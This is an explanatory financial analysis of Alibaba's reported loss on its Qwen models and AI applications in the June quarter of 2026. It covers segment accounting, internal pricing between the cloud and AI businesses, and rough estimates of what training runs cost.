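# Alibaba's US$2 billion quarterly loss on Qwen and its AI applications

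## What Alibaba reported and how to read the figures

On 20 August 2026, the Chinese technology company Alibaba Group reported that its AI Labs and Applications segment lost RMB13,861 million (US$2,043 million) in the three months ended 30 June. The segment develops Alibaba's Qwen models and runs its consumer AI assistant. The same businesses lost RMB3,224 million in the same quarter a year earlier. Their revenue in the 2026 quarter was RMB3,338 million, so they lost a little over four yuan for every yuan of sales. The whole group's operating profit fell 57% over the same period. These figures come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), published through the Hong Kong stock exchange.

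Alibaba makes most of its money from online shopping. It runs the Taobao and Tmall marketplaces in China and AliExpress abroad, and it owns Alibaba Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other companies. Its revenue for the quarter ending in June 2026 was RMB268,953 million (US$39.6 billion), and it had 132,165 employees at the end of that quarter. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong.

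Qwen (Qianwen in Chinese) is Alibaba's family of AI models. It includes large language models, which read and write text, and models that also handle images, sound and video. Alibaba publishes the weights (the numerical parameters produced by training) of many of these models, so anyone can download and run them. In a results summary from the same day, Alibaba (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models and more than 300,000 models that other developers had derived from them.

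Consumers can use these models through the Qwen app, which answers questions and shops for them on Taobao and Tmall. The public beta opened in November 2025 and passed 10 million downloads within a week, according to Alibaba. By August 2026, the company counted 250 million people who had used the app's AI features to shop for the first time. That month, it began selling subscriptions for professional functions. The June quarter of 2025 ended months before the public beta, which affects the comparison with the previous year.

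Alibaba attributed the larger loss to "increased investment in AI capabilities" and "higher inference cost related to Qwen app". Inference is the computation that runs a trained model each time someone uses it. The company did not give an amount for either cause or define "AI capabilities", which might cover computing for training, researchers' pay, data or all of these. The announcement therefore doesn't show how much of the extra loss came from developing Qwen and how much from running it.

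### The four segments

Alibaba reported these results under new business segments for the first time. It moved its AI model labs, the Qwen consumer business and the workplace AI agent QwenWork from a mixed segment named "All others" into a new one, AI Labs and Applications (the AI segment). It combined Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer T-Head into AI Cloud and Compute Services (the cloud segment). Its Chinese and international shopping businesses became Alibaba E-commerce Group. All others now mainly contains Alibaba Health, the mapping service Amap, a film and media group and a games company.

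Alibaba publishes revenue and adjusted EBITA, a measure of profit, for each segment. A negative adjusted EBITA is a loss. The amounts below are in millions of renminbi.

| Segment | Revenue, June quarter 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Adjusted EBITA, June quarter 2025 | Adjusted EBITA, June quarter 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba E-commerce Group | 205,862 | +4% | 39,988 | 39,749 |
| AI Cloud and Compute Services | 48,437 | +45% | 2,419 | 5,628 |
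| AI Labs and Applications | 3,338 | +16% | −3,224 | −13,861 |
| All others | 28,803 | +1% | 687 | −3,343 |
| Unallocated items and eliminations | −17,487 | | −1,026 | −844 |
| Group | 268,953 | +9% | 38,844 | 27,329 |

The row for unallocated items and eliminations contains head-office costs that Alibaba does not assign to any segment. It also removes sales between segments, which would otherwise be counted twice.

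E-commerce earns most of Alibaba's profit. Its adjusted EBITA was seven times the cloud segment's and barely changed from a year earlier. The cloud segment more than doubled its profit to RMB5,628 million, but that would have covered only about 40% of the AI segment's loss, so e-commerce had to cover the rest. The AI loss rose from 8% of e-commerce profit in the June quarter of 2025 to 35% in the June quarter of 2026.

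The AI segment's revenue equals only about 1.2% of the group's, but its loss is large enough to change the group's overall result by a third. The "All others" segment swung from a small profit to a loss, which Alibaba attributed to more investment in technology businesses. The US$2 billion figure doesn't include that loss.

### How much larger the loss became

The loss was RMB13,861 million, 4.3 times the RMB3,224 million loss a year before. Alibaba printed the change as "(330)%" because the loss grew by RMB10,637 million, which is 330% of the earlier loss. A 330% increase brings the loss to 430% of its earlier size, so the two figures agree. The brackets mark a negative number. Alibaba explains in a footnote that it shows a widening loss as negative growth and a narrowing loss as positive growth.

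The trade press rounded the increase in the loss. TechCentral.ie's *Loss at Alibaba’s AI division quadruples, Qwen embraced* (2026) is close enough for a headline, although an exact quadrupling would have produced a loss of RMB12,896 million, nearly a billion yuan less than the actual one. "Four times more" is a worse phrase, because some readers will take it to mean four times the old loss and others five times, or RMB16,120 million, and the actual loss lies between the two.

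Even the correct multiple is a poor guide to how fast spending grew, because a loss is costs minus revenue and can grow much faster than either. Adding the loss back to revenue gives the segment's costs, as adjusted EBITA counts them: RMB6,106 million in the June quarter of 2025 and RMB17,199 million in the June quarter of 2026. Spending on Qwen and its applications thus rose to 2.8 times its earlier level while revenue rose only 16%, so the loss more than quadrupled.

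Converting the losses to dollars can produce yet another multiple. Alibaba keeps its accounts in renminbi and translated the 2026 figures at RMB6.7851 to the dollar, the rate on 30 June 2026. A year earlier it used a rate of about 7.16. At that rate, the year-earlier loss of RMB3,224 million comes to about US$450 million, and the 2026 loss of US$2,043 million is 4.5 times as much. This multiple differs from the renminbi one only because the renminbi strengthened. Alibaba calculates its percentages from the renminbi amounts, which is safer.

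### Which profit each headline used

News reports on the results gave the fall in profit as 30%, 57% or 75%. All three figures are correct, but they refer to different measures of profit.

The AI segment's US$2 billion loss is measured in adjusted EBITA (adjusted earnings before interest, tax and amortization), which fell 30% for the group. Alibaba calculates it by taking net income and removing interest, tax, gains and losses on investments, and its share of the results of companies it partly owns, such as the payments firm Ant Group. It also removes non-cash share-based pay, amortization of intangible assets, write-downs of goodwill (the premium paid for acquired companies over the value of their identifiable assets), and provisions for matters outside ordinary business. The measure is meant to show how the operations themselves are doing.

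Adjusted EBITA is calculated after deducting depreciation of equipment, which is a large cost for an AI business. When a company buys a server, it spreads the price over the years it expects to use the machine. Alibaba's capital expenditure in the June quarter was RMB67,678 million, nearly five times the AI segment's loss, and most of it will reduce profit only in later periods. Depreciation and related property costs across the group were RMB11,814 million in the quarter, up from RMB6,891 million.

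A similar measure, adjusted EBITDA, also excludes depreciation. It was RMB39,143 million (US$5.8 billion), compared with RMB27,329 million (US$4.0 billion) for adjusted EBITA. The two are easy to confuse. TechCentral.ie, for example, gave the group's EBITDA as US$4 billion, which is the adjusted EBITA figure.

Income from operations, the operating profit under US accounting rules, fell 57%, from RMB34,988 million to RMB15,161 million. It is lower than adjusted EBITA, which was RMB27,329 million, because it also deducts RMB2,962 million of share-based pay, RMB665 million of amortization, and RMB8,541 million of goodwill write-downs and other items, including a provision for a European Union fine. The 57% fall therefore includes costs unrelated to Qwen.

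Net income, which is calculated after investment gains, interest and tax, fell 75%, from RMB42,382 million to RMB10,444 million. Reuters used this figure in its headline, *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026). But part of the fall came from an RMB8,372 million drop in investment and interest income, which reflects changes in the value and sale of Alibaba's holdings in other companies, not spending on AI infrastructure.

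Alibaba does not publish income from operations or net income for the AI segment, so it is a mistake to write that Qwen made a "net loss" of US$2 billion. Nobody outside the company can work out the right number, because Alibaba breaks down share-based pay by function and type of award but not by segment. Even if all the group's non-cash share-based pay had gone to staff of the AI segment, which is far from likely, the loss would have been only about a fifth larger. Comparing the loss with those of other AI developers is harder, because adjusted EBITA has no standard definition under US accounting rules, and Alibaba warns that other companies may calculate measures of the same name differently.

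### Unaudited figures, recast figures and the calendar

The results are unaudited, as is normal for a quarterly announcement. The segment figures also depend on how management divides costs among the businesses, which can move a loss from one segment to another without changing the group total.

Alibaba recalculated its segment figures for the year-earlier quarter because AI Labs and Applications did not exist as a segment in 2025. The segment's loss of RMB3,224 million for that quarter is one of these recast figures. The group totals did not change. For the June quarter of 2025, the 2026 announcement shows the same revenue of RMB247,652 million and income from operations of RMB34,988 million that Alibaba first reported. The original results have no line for the AI segment, so readers cannot use them to check the earlier loss.

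Alibaba's fiscal year ends on 31 March. Its *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* covers the last quarter of fiscal year 2026, so April to June 2026 is the first quarter of fiscal year 2027, and July to September is the second. Journalists often use calendar quarters instead. TechCentral.ie uses "second quarter" to mean April to June. In the *Beijing News*, 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, follows the company's numbering and uses it to mean July to September. 饶 (2026) uses "Q3" for those same months in the headline *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Alibaba's own announcements avoid this confusion by naming each quarter after its last month, as in "June quarter" and "September quarter".

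Alibaba reported its September-quarter results on 19 November 2026. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (饶 and 王, 2026) gives the AI segment's loss as RMB10,503 million, about 25% less than in the June quarter but still about three times the RMB3,435 million loss in the September quarter of 2025.

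## What the AI segment contains and how it deals with the cloud business

Alibaba was already losing money on Qwen in 2025, but outsiders could not see how much until it began reporting the new segment. Before then, Alibaba reported a single profit figure for "All others", which combined the AI businesses with the Freshippo supermarkets, the logistics company Cainiao and several other businesses.

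Management had already grouped the AI businesses together by May. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) described a new Alibaba Token Hub Business Group (ATH), whose mission was "creating, delivering, and applying tokens". A token is a unit of text, a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes, and companies usually charge for a model's use by the token. ATH covered the layer above the chips and data centers: the models, the consumer and workplace applications, and model-as-a-service (MaaS), which is paid access to models over the internet.

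Alibaba did not list MaaS, which sells other companies the use of models, as part of the AI segment, so the segment looks like ATH without that business. In May, Alibaba's workplace agent platform was Wukong, but by August the company was presenting QwenWork in that role. Alibaba did not list Wukong among the units that were moving, so it is unclear whether Wukong's costs moved.

### Where each activity falls

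In its June-quarter results, Alibaba named the units in each segment but did not assign every product to a segment. Some entries below are therefore based on how executives described the product.

| Activity | Segment with the outside revenue | Segment with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developing Qwen models | Depends on how Alibaba sells them | AI |
| Qwen app | AI | AI |
| QwenWork | AI | AI |
| T-Head chips | Cloud | Cloud |
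| Computing rented to other companies | Cloud | Cloud |
| Paid access to Qwen models (MaaS) | Cloud, very probably | Cloud for running them, AI for developing them |
| AI features in Taobao | E-commerce | E-commerce, at least in part |

The AI segment bears the cost of running the Qwen app and should receive its subscription revenue. But when someone uses the app to buy from a Taobao merchant, the resulting commission or advertising income presumably goes to the e-commerce segment, which includes Taobao. Alibaba presents the app as a way to "expand the customer reach of our e-commerce business", but its segment results give no sign of a referral payment from Taobao to the Qwen business. Without such a payment, the AI segment bears the cost of handling these purchases in the app while e-commerce keeps the income.

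QwenWork reaches companies partly through Alibaba Cloud and DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging service. DingTalk does not appear in the segment lists. A company that buys DingTalk and QwenWork together may therefore be paying two segments, and Alibaba would have to decide how to split the payment between them.

The cloud segment bears T-Head's design costs. An executive said on the August earnings call that Alibaba had shipped more than 500,000 of T-Head's previous generation of AI chips, according to a transcript from the investment site Statementdog, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. If chips designed in-house make servers cheaper, the savings first appear in the cloud segment, and the model labs benefit only if Alibaba charges them less for computing.

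Most of the servers probably belong to the cloud segment as well. Alibaba attributed the group's larger cash outflow in the June quarter mainly to spending on cloud infrastructure. If the cloud segment does own the servers, it would record their depreciation, and the labs would bear their share through internal charges.

Some AI products fall outside both segments. Alibaba launched the Qwen Shopping Assistant in the Taobao app in May and reports on it under e-commerce. It attributed the 1% fall in e-commerce profit partly to investment in "user experiences and technology". Executives discussed Accio Work, an AI agent for cross-border merchants, as part of the wholesale business. Accio Work had more than 50,000 paying merchants shortly after its launch. The AI segment's accounts therefore leave out some of Alibaba's income from AI applications and some of its spending on them.

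### Where Alibaba books paid access to Qwen models

Companies and software developers can pay to use Qwen models through Bailian, Alibaba's model-as-a-service (MaaS) platform. Executives did not say on the August call which segment includes that revenue, but their remarks strongly suggest it is the cloud segment.

Chief executive Eddie Wu listed MaaS among the products behind the 45% growth in Alibaba Cloud's external revenue, which implies that Alibaba books MaaS revenue there. Wu also said that AI-related product revenue includes computing, MaaS and AI applications, and chief financial officer Toby Xu said it made up 35% of external cloud revenue. In Statementdog's transcript of the call, another answer placed computing power, cloud infrastructure and AI inference in "one core business segment".

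The size of the MaaS business supports this reading. By August, MaaS revenue had passed an annual rate of RMB16 billion, or about RMB4 billion a quarter. The AI segment's entire revenue in the September quarter was RMB4.435 billion, according to 饶, which included the Qwen app and QwenWork. If it also included MaaS, only roughly RMB0.4 billion would be left for those two products combined.

Two details leave this uncertain. Alibaba's annual report includes MaaS in the layer that ATH anchors, but also describes the cloud group as offering it to customers. Both can be true if ATH develops the service and the cloud group sells it. The RMB16 billion figure is also slightly ambiguous, because Wu first gave it for "model and application services, including MaaS", while a later answer on the same call used it for MaaS alone. Some of the application revenue could belong to the AI segment.

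If the cloud segment books MaaS revenue, it receives what customers pay for Qwen models, while the AI segment pays for the researchers and training. Alibaba could correct for this mismatch by having the cloud segment pay the labs a fee for each use of their models, but executives did not say whether it does.

Their comments on margins don't settle the question. Alibaba's own models bring in most of Bailian's revenue, and the platform's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service) is very similar on those models and on other developers' models. The margins could be similar because Bailian pays comparable fees to Alibaba's labs and to outside developers, or because it pays little to either, as it might with models whose weights anyone can download. In either case, the margin would normally exclude the labs' research spending, so Bailian could have a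 healthy margin even if Alibaba were losing a lot of money developing Qwen.

### What happens when the labs use Alibaba's own servers

Alibaba's AI labs need a great deal of computing, which they can get from Alibaba Cloud. Suppose they use computing that costs the cloud segment RMB80 to provide, at an internal price of RMB100. The cloud segment records RMB100 of revenue and RMB20 of profit, while the AI segment records a cost of RMB100. The group as a whole has made no sale and has a cost of only RMB80, so Alibaba removes the RMB100 from group revenue through an accounting entry called an inter-segment elimination.

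If Alibaba raised the internal price to RMB120, the AI segment's loss would grow by RMB20 and the cloud segment's profit would grow by the same amount. Computing use and the group's profit would not change. Each segment's result therefore depends on a price that Alibaba sets.

Alibaba eliminated RMB18,270 million of internal sales across all its segments in the June quarter of 2026. It did not give the cloud segment's share, but figures from the August call allow an estimate. AI-related products brought in RMB12,376 million, or 35% of external cloud revenue, so external revenue was about RMB35.4 billion. The segment's total revenue was RMB48.4 billion, which leaves about RMB13 billion, or 27%, for sales to other parts of Alibaba. Because the 35% is rounded, actual internal sales could be several hundred million yuan higher or lower.

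That RMB13 billion includes computing for Taobao, Amap and every other Alibaba business, so the AI segment bought at most that much, and probably much less. At least RMB4 billion of the segment's RMB17.2 billion of costs must therefore have gone on something other than Alibaba's own cloud, such as staff, marketing or outside suppliers.

Total and external cloud revenue both grew 45% over the year, so internal cloud sales should also have grown by about 45%, or roughly RMB4 billion. Yet the elimination for the whole group rose by only RMB1.7 billion. If the RMB13 billion estimate is right, sales among Alibaba's other businesses must have fallen by more than RMB2 billion. That is possible, since Alibaba merged several of its shopping businesses that year, but it is a reason to treat the estimate as approximate.

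Alibaba did not disclose the internal price that the cloud segment charges the AI segment for computing, either in its segment results or on the August call. It might be the market price, the bare cost or something in between, and the choice could considerably affect both segments' results. If, purely for illustration, half of the AI segment's costs in the June quarter were payments to the cloud segment, a 10% change in the internal price would move about RMB860 million from one segment to the other, equal to 6% of the AI segment's loss and 15% of the cloud segment's profit.

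The cloud segment's adjusted EBITA was 11.6% of its revenue in the June quarter and 14.5% in the September quarter. Xu attributed the June-quarter improvement to economies of scale and to "stronger pricing power of AI-related products" while computing is scarce. If internal prices follow market prices, Alibaba's own labs would also be paying more, and part of the cloud segment's margin improvement would also appear as part of the AI segment's loss. If Alibaba charges its labs at cost, the improvement came from outside customers and lower expenses.

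Alibaba's accounts contain a small clue that at least some of its businesses charge each other more than cost. In the June quarter, the company deducted RMB681 million from adjusted EBITA as inter-segment elimination, up from RMB607 million a year earlier. Simple internal sales need no such deduction, because one segment's revenue cancels the other's cost. A company usually makes one when a segment has sold something at a profit and the buyer still holds it as an asset, as with equipment. The deduction covers all segments, so it doesn't show what rate the Qwen labs pay.

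### Why external cloud revenue grew faster than the total

In the September quarter of 2026, the cloud segment's revenue rose 53% to RMB60.973 billion, and its revenue from outside customers rose 64%, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). The rest of the segment's revenue, which comes from Alibaba's own businesses, must therefore have grown by less than 53%.

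How much less depends on the share of cloud revenue that came from outside customers a year earlier. If that share is *s*, then:

internal growth = (53% − 64% × *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

The June-quarter estimate suggests a share of about 73%. Internal sales grew by about 27% if *s* is 70%, and by 20% if *s* is 75%. Across that range, outside customers accounted for roughly 85% to 90% of the additional revenue.

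A year earlier, internal demand raised the total. Alibaba reported cloud growth of 34% for the September quarter of 2025, before T-Head joined the segment, but only 29% from outside customers. Management would not promise that growth would accelerate further, and the investment research firm Morningstar cited quarterly swings in internal AI use as one reason for its caution. External growth is the better measure of demand for Alibaba's cloud because the company can raise the total by training more of its own models.

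Even external revenue mixes different kinds of sale. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports 67% growth in recurring external revenue, which leaves out "compute equipment solutions". The equipment business must have grown more slowly than the rest. "External" means outside the consolidated group, so sales to companies that Alibaba only partly owns, such as Ant Group, would normally count as external.

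Alibaba attributed the growth partly to the training and inference needs of "AI labs". 陈 (2026) reported in *阿里最新财报* that customers in the internet, car, robotics, finance and biotechnology industries were also quickly expanding their use of the cloud. The phrase "AI labs" is ambiguous because Alibaba's own segment is called AI Labs and Applications. 饶 took it to mean companies that develop models, and wrote that demand was spreading from them to other industries.

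That is probably right. On the August call, an executive said that several hundred companies, including developers of large models, were using T-Head chips through Alibaba Cloud. The growth figures also limit how much the ambiguity matters. If internal buyers of all kinds supplied only 10% to 15% of the additional revenue, Alibaba's own labs cannot have been its main source.

### Adding the two segments together

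Adding the two results cancels out the internal price of computing in dealings between the labs and the cloud. The table shows the combined result for four quarters, using adjusted EBITA in millions of renminbi. The cloud profit for the September quarter of 2025 is approximate because it is derived from the 2026 figure and its 121% growth.

| | June quarter 2025 | September quarter 2025 | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
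|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloud segment | 2,419 | about 4,000 | 5,628 | 8,838 |
| AI segment | −3,224 | −3,435 | −13,861 | −10,503 |
| Combined | −805 | about 565 | −8,233 | −1,665 |

Together, the two segments nearly broke even in mid-2025. Their combined loss in the June quarter of 2026 was about ten times that of a year earlier, despite the cloud segment's higher profit. It then shrank by RMB6,568 million in a single quarter. The AI segment's smaller loss accounted for RMB3,358 million of that improvement and the cloud segment's larger profit for RMB3,210 million. A change in internal prices could have altered this split without changing the total.

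Adding the segments together also puts the cost of developing Qwen and the revenue from selling access to it as MaaS in the same total, regardless of which segment books the sale or whether the cloud business pays the labs a fee. The total includes any saving from T-Head's chips, whichever segment records it.

Adding the two segments together works for profit but not for revenue. Their June-quarter revenues total RMB51,775 million, but that includes whatever the AI segment paid the cloud segment. Dividing the combined loss by that total would understate the loss relative to sales.

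The cloud segment also sells computing to Taobao and other Alibaba businesses, and the internal price of those sales still affects the combined result. If the e-commerce business pays more than the computing costs to provide, some of its profit is recorded in the cloud segment and offsets part of the AI loss. The combined result excludes Taobao's shopping assistant, the merchants' agent Accio Work and the technology businesses in the "All others" segment.

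The combined figure also does not measure how much Alibaba makes or loses on AI. About 65% of external cloud revenue in the June quarter came from products that Alibaba does not class as AI-related, and the segment also includes ordinary computing and storage for the group's own businesses. Profit from those older services offsets part of the cost of Qwen. Without them, the result could be considerably worse than minus RMB8,233 million. It could also be less bad than that suggests, because Wu said that AI-related products have significantly higher gross margins than the average cloud product. Alibaba does not disclose the operating profit of its AI-related cloud products, so the actual result cannot be determined.

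## What it costs to develop the Qwen models

Alibaba gave "investment in AI capabilities" as one reason for the AI segment's larger loss. That investment can include experiments, in which researchers train small models to test a new design, data mix or method, and the final training run, which produces the model that the company releases. That run usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, and ends with post-training, which improves the model at narrower tasks such as writing code. The company also has to buy, clean or generate data and pay its researchers and engineers.

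Alibaba repeats much of this work for each type of model. In its June-quarter results, Alibaba listed new language, coding, video, audio, image and music models. By September, it also had a simultaneous interpreter and a new version of its "world model", which generates interactive scenes, according to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026).

Alibaba has published some information about this work, but not what it spends on each part:

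| Part of development | What Alibaba has published |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Results of some automated experiments, but no spending |
| Final training runs | Sizes of recent flagship models and the number of training tokens for one earlier model, but no spending |
| Data | No spending |
| Staff | Headcount and share-based pay for the group, but not for the AI labs |
| Video, audio, image and music models | Names and abilities, but no spending on any of them |

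On the August call, a Citigroup analyst asked how much of Alibaba's capital expenditure went to training and how much to other uses. According to Statementdog's transcript, an executive described the business model at length but gave no breakdown.

### Product development expense

The closest published figure to the cost of developing Qwen is the group's product development expense, which rose 50% year on year, from RMB15,001 million to RMB22,529 million in the June quarter of 2026. Excluding share-based pay, the increase was RMB7,517 million. Alibaba attributed the increase to technology infrastructure costs and research and development staff, but did not say how much each contributed.

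This expense covers the whole group, including engineers who work on Taobao, Alibaba Cloud and T-Head's chips. Excluding share-based pay, it was RMB21.1 billion, more than the AI segment's total costs of RMB17.2 billion. At least RMB3.9 billion of it must therefore have come from other businesses, even if the AI segment spent nothing on marketing or running the Qwen app.

The RMB7.5 billion increase in product development expense gives a rough limit on how much of the AI segment's extra spending went to development. The segment's costs rose by RMB11.1 billion over the year, so even if it had caused the entire increase in development expense, about RMB3.6 billion of its extra costs would have come from elsewhere, such as running or promoting the Qwen app. The limit is only rough because development spending in other businesses may have fallen. The segment's costs may also include a markup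 that the group's accounts exclude, on computing from Alibaba Cloud.

The AI segment's loss leaves out researchers' non-cash share-based pay. Across the group, share-based pay within product development was RMB1,477 million in the quarter, almost the same as a year earlier. Any large rise in researchers' pay would therefore have been mostly in cash, which the loss includes.

### How to estimate the cost of a training run

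Outsiders can estimate the cost of a final run from the size of the model and the amount of text used to train it. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is:

computation = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The result is a number of arithmetic operations. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per active parameter.

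Only active parameters count because the large Qwen models use a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the model consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The others do no calculation for that token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but activates only 13 billion per token. Mixtral needs about as much computation as an ordinary model with 13 billion parameters, but enough memory for all 47 billion.

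Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released in August 2026, activates a much smaller share. According to Qwen's model card, a published description of the model, it has 2.4 trillion parameters and activates 95 billion of them, or 4%. In each expert layer, the router picks ten of 512 experts for each token, and one further expert is always active.

As an illustration, suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

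1. The run needs 6 × 100 billion × 40 trillion = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.
2. If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes 6 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 17 million chip-hours.
3. At US$2 per chip-hour, it costs about US$33 million.

With 10,000 chips working together, the run would take about ten weeks.

Published Qwen figures can replace some of these assumptions. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters. Its model card does not include a token count, but Alibaba Cloud reported pretraining an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, on 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.8-Max used the same number, its pretraining run needed about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and cost US$28.5 million. This estimate still assumes the chips' training speed and the hourly price Alibaba's labs pay, because Alibaba has published neither.

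Counting all 2.4 trillion parameters would raise this estimate to about US$720 million, 25 times too high.

### One final run is small beside the loss

The AI segment lost US$2,043 million in the June quarter, enough to pay for about 61 runs like the one in the example. This comparison could be wrong if the example's assumptions are too favorable, so the table shows the results under several others. Each row changes only the assumptions listed in it and keeps the example's values for the rest.

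| Assumptions | Cost of one run | Share of the quarterly loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original example | US$33 million | 1.6% |
| 95 billion active parameters (Qwen3.8-Max), 36 trillion tokens | US$28.5 million | 1.4% |
| 71 billion active parameters (Qwen4-Max), 36 trillion tokens | US$21 million | 1.0% |
| Chips half as fast | US$67 million | 3.3% |
| US$4 per chip-hour | US$67 million | 3.3% |
| 100 trillion tokens | US$83 million | 4.1% |
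| 100 trillion tokens, chips half as fast and US$4 per chip-hour | US$333 million | 16% |

Even the most expensive case accounts for about a sixth of the loss. The loss has grown by about US$1.6 billion since the June quarter of 2025, at the 2026 exchange rate, and this case would account for only about a fifth of that increase.

However, the formula leaves out part of post-training. In reinforcement learning, a common post-training method, the model attempts a task many times and the training program reinforces the successful attempts. The formula does not count the computing used to generate those attempts. Qwen's notes on its open models describe reinforcement learning "across million-agent environments", which suggests that it used a lot of computing for this. If post-training used as much computing as pretraining, the run in the example would cost US$67 million.

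With larger models, a single training run could also cost a substantial fraction of the quarterly loss. In September, Alibaba (2026) announced that its Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 models would have 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have roughly 300 billion to 400 billion active parameters if it activated the same share as recent Qwen flagships. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would cost about US$100 million to US$130 million under the example's other assumptions. If the training data grew in proportion to the model, the cost would be US$400 million to US$550 million, or a fifth to a quarter of the June-quarter loss.

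### Experiments may cost more than final runs

Developing Qwen may be expensive even if one final training run costs little. Before a large run, researchers may test many designs that are never released. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs of released models.

If the US$33 million final run in the example used a fifth of Alibaba's research computing, all of that computing would have cost about US$167 million, or 8% of the quarterly loss. If it used a tenth, the total would be US$333 million, or 16%. These figures allow for only one flagship run and exclude staff. If the table's most expensive run used a tenth, the total would be US$3.3 billion, more than the whole loss. So final runs probably cost little compared with the loss, but research computing as a whole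 could account for a large part of it.

OpenAI's split of computing between experiments and final training runs is only a rough guide to Alibaba's. OpenAI had far more money for computing than most developers, which may have allowed it to run more experiments for each model it released. Alibaba also trains many separate models, so final runs could take a larger share of its computing. But it changes its model designs often, which requires experiments.

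Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, reports that a new architecture made training more efficient for Qwen4-Max, the flagship that followed Qwen3.8-Max. During training, corrections travel backwards through a model's layers. Many models have a single shortcut that lets these corrections skip layers, while Qwen4-Max has four, with a gate that controls the flow. This reduces errors during training, which lowers its cost. Qwen4-Max also activates 71 billion parameters per token, 25% fewer than Qwen3.8-Max, so by the rule of thumb its pretraining needs 25% less computation per token. The 71 billion excludes 328 billion extra parameters that act as a kind of cache for the results of common calculations.

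Alibaba first tested parts of its next architecture in a smaller model. IT168 reports that the design of Qwen3.8-Flash cut training costs by nearly 90%, but does not give the cost before or after the change. The percentage therefore can't be converted into an amount of money or applied to Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba has also begun to automate experiments. Qwen3.8-Max worked for more than a month without human involvement, building training pipelines, preparing data, designing experiments and finding faults. It completed 33 rounds of improvement. Alibaba credited this work and other post-training techniques with raising the model's score from 40 to 45 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Automation could let Alibaba use fewer researchers for each experiment, but it also makes it easy to run many more experiments, so total spending could still rise.

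Management expects training to become cheaper relative to the rest of the business. On the August call, Toby Xu predicted that the AI segment's loss would narrow over the coming quarters, partly because model training would become more efficient. Xu gave no amount, but would have had little reason to mention training if its cost were trivial. The prediction doesn't extend beyond those quarters, and Alibaba could later spend the savings on the much larger models it has planned.

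### A new flagship every few months

By its annual report of 20 May 2026, Alibaba had updated the Qwen family three times in three months, and its latest flagship was Qwen3.7-Max. Quartz (2026) reported the release of Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. Alibaba published that model's weights on 12 August, according to Qwen's release notes, and those of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B two days later.

Qwen4-Max came about three and a half months after Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba opened a limited preview on 11 November and made the model generally available on 16 November, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The model has 2.4 trillion main parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, but this time Alibaba kept the weights closed.

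If Alibaba trained a new flagship from scratch every three months, the final training runs would cost US$33 million a quarter under the example's assumptions, or about US$133 million a year. The company would also have to keep paying for research teams and experiments between releases, because work on the next model starts before the current one is finished.

A new version doesn't always need a full training run. In early September, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max-0902, an update improved through post-training for coding and office work, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). Even a new model number may not mean a full run. Qwen3.8 uses the architecture of Qwen3.5, and if Alibaba also started from the older model's weights, it may have avoided repeating part of the pretraining. Multiplying the number of releases by the cost of a full run would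 therefore probably overstate the total cost.

Alibaba also incurs development costs before it releases a model. Qwen3.8-Max came out five weeks after the June quarter ended, so Alibaba probably did much of the work on it during that quarter. It was still training Qwen 4 on 22 September, so part of that model's cost fell in the September quarter. Even so, the AI segment's loss shrank to RMB10.5 billion that quarter. This fits the estimate that a final training run is a small part of the segment's costs, although savings elsewhere could have offset the cost of a more expensive run.

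### Whether open weights pay for themselves

Qwen3.8-Max was the first of Alibaba's largest models to have open weights. Publishing a model's weights can reduce its developer's revenue. Other cloud companies can sell access to the model without having paid to train it, so they can charge less, and the developer may have to lower its own price. Large customers can also run the model on their own servers and pay the developer nothing.

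Some companies appear to use open Qwen models to save money. IT168 reports that Reuters is developing its own models from Qwen to reduce long-term costs and dependence on closed models. Pinterest has built a shopping assistant with Qwen, and its chief executive put the cost at less than 8% of that of comparable closed models. Neither example shows how much the company pays Alibaba, if anything. Users of Qwen3.8-27B may not need a cloud service, since the model runs on a computer with a consumer graphics card.

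Download counts are also a poor measure of lost revenue. People downloaded Qwen3.8 models more than 56 million times in about a month, but many of those people would never have paid for access, and one user can download the same model repeatedly.

On the August call, Eddie Wu argued that "a thriving open-source model ecosystem drives greater demand for our cloud computing services". His claim is more plausible for the largest models than for small ones. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, notes that running the open version of Qwen3.8-Max requires "data-center-scale" computing. Most users would have to rent that computing, but they could rent it from one of Alibaba's competitors.

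Developers who want all the features of Qwen3.8-Max still have to pay to use Alibaba's own service. The open version accepts only text and always writes out its reasoning before answering, according to Qwen's model card. The paid version also accepts images, can answer without the reasoning step, handles longer inputs by default and includes built-in tools.

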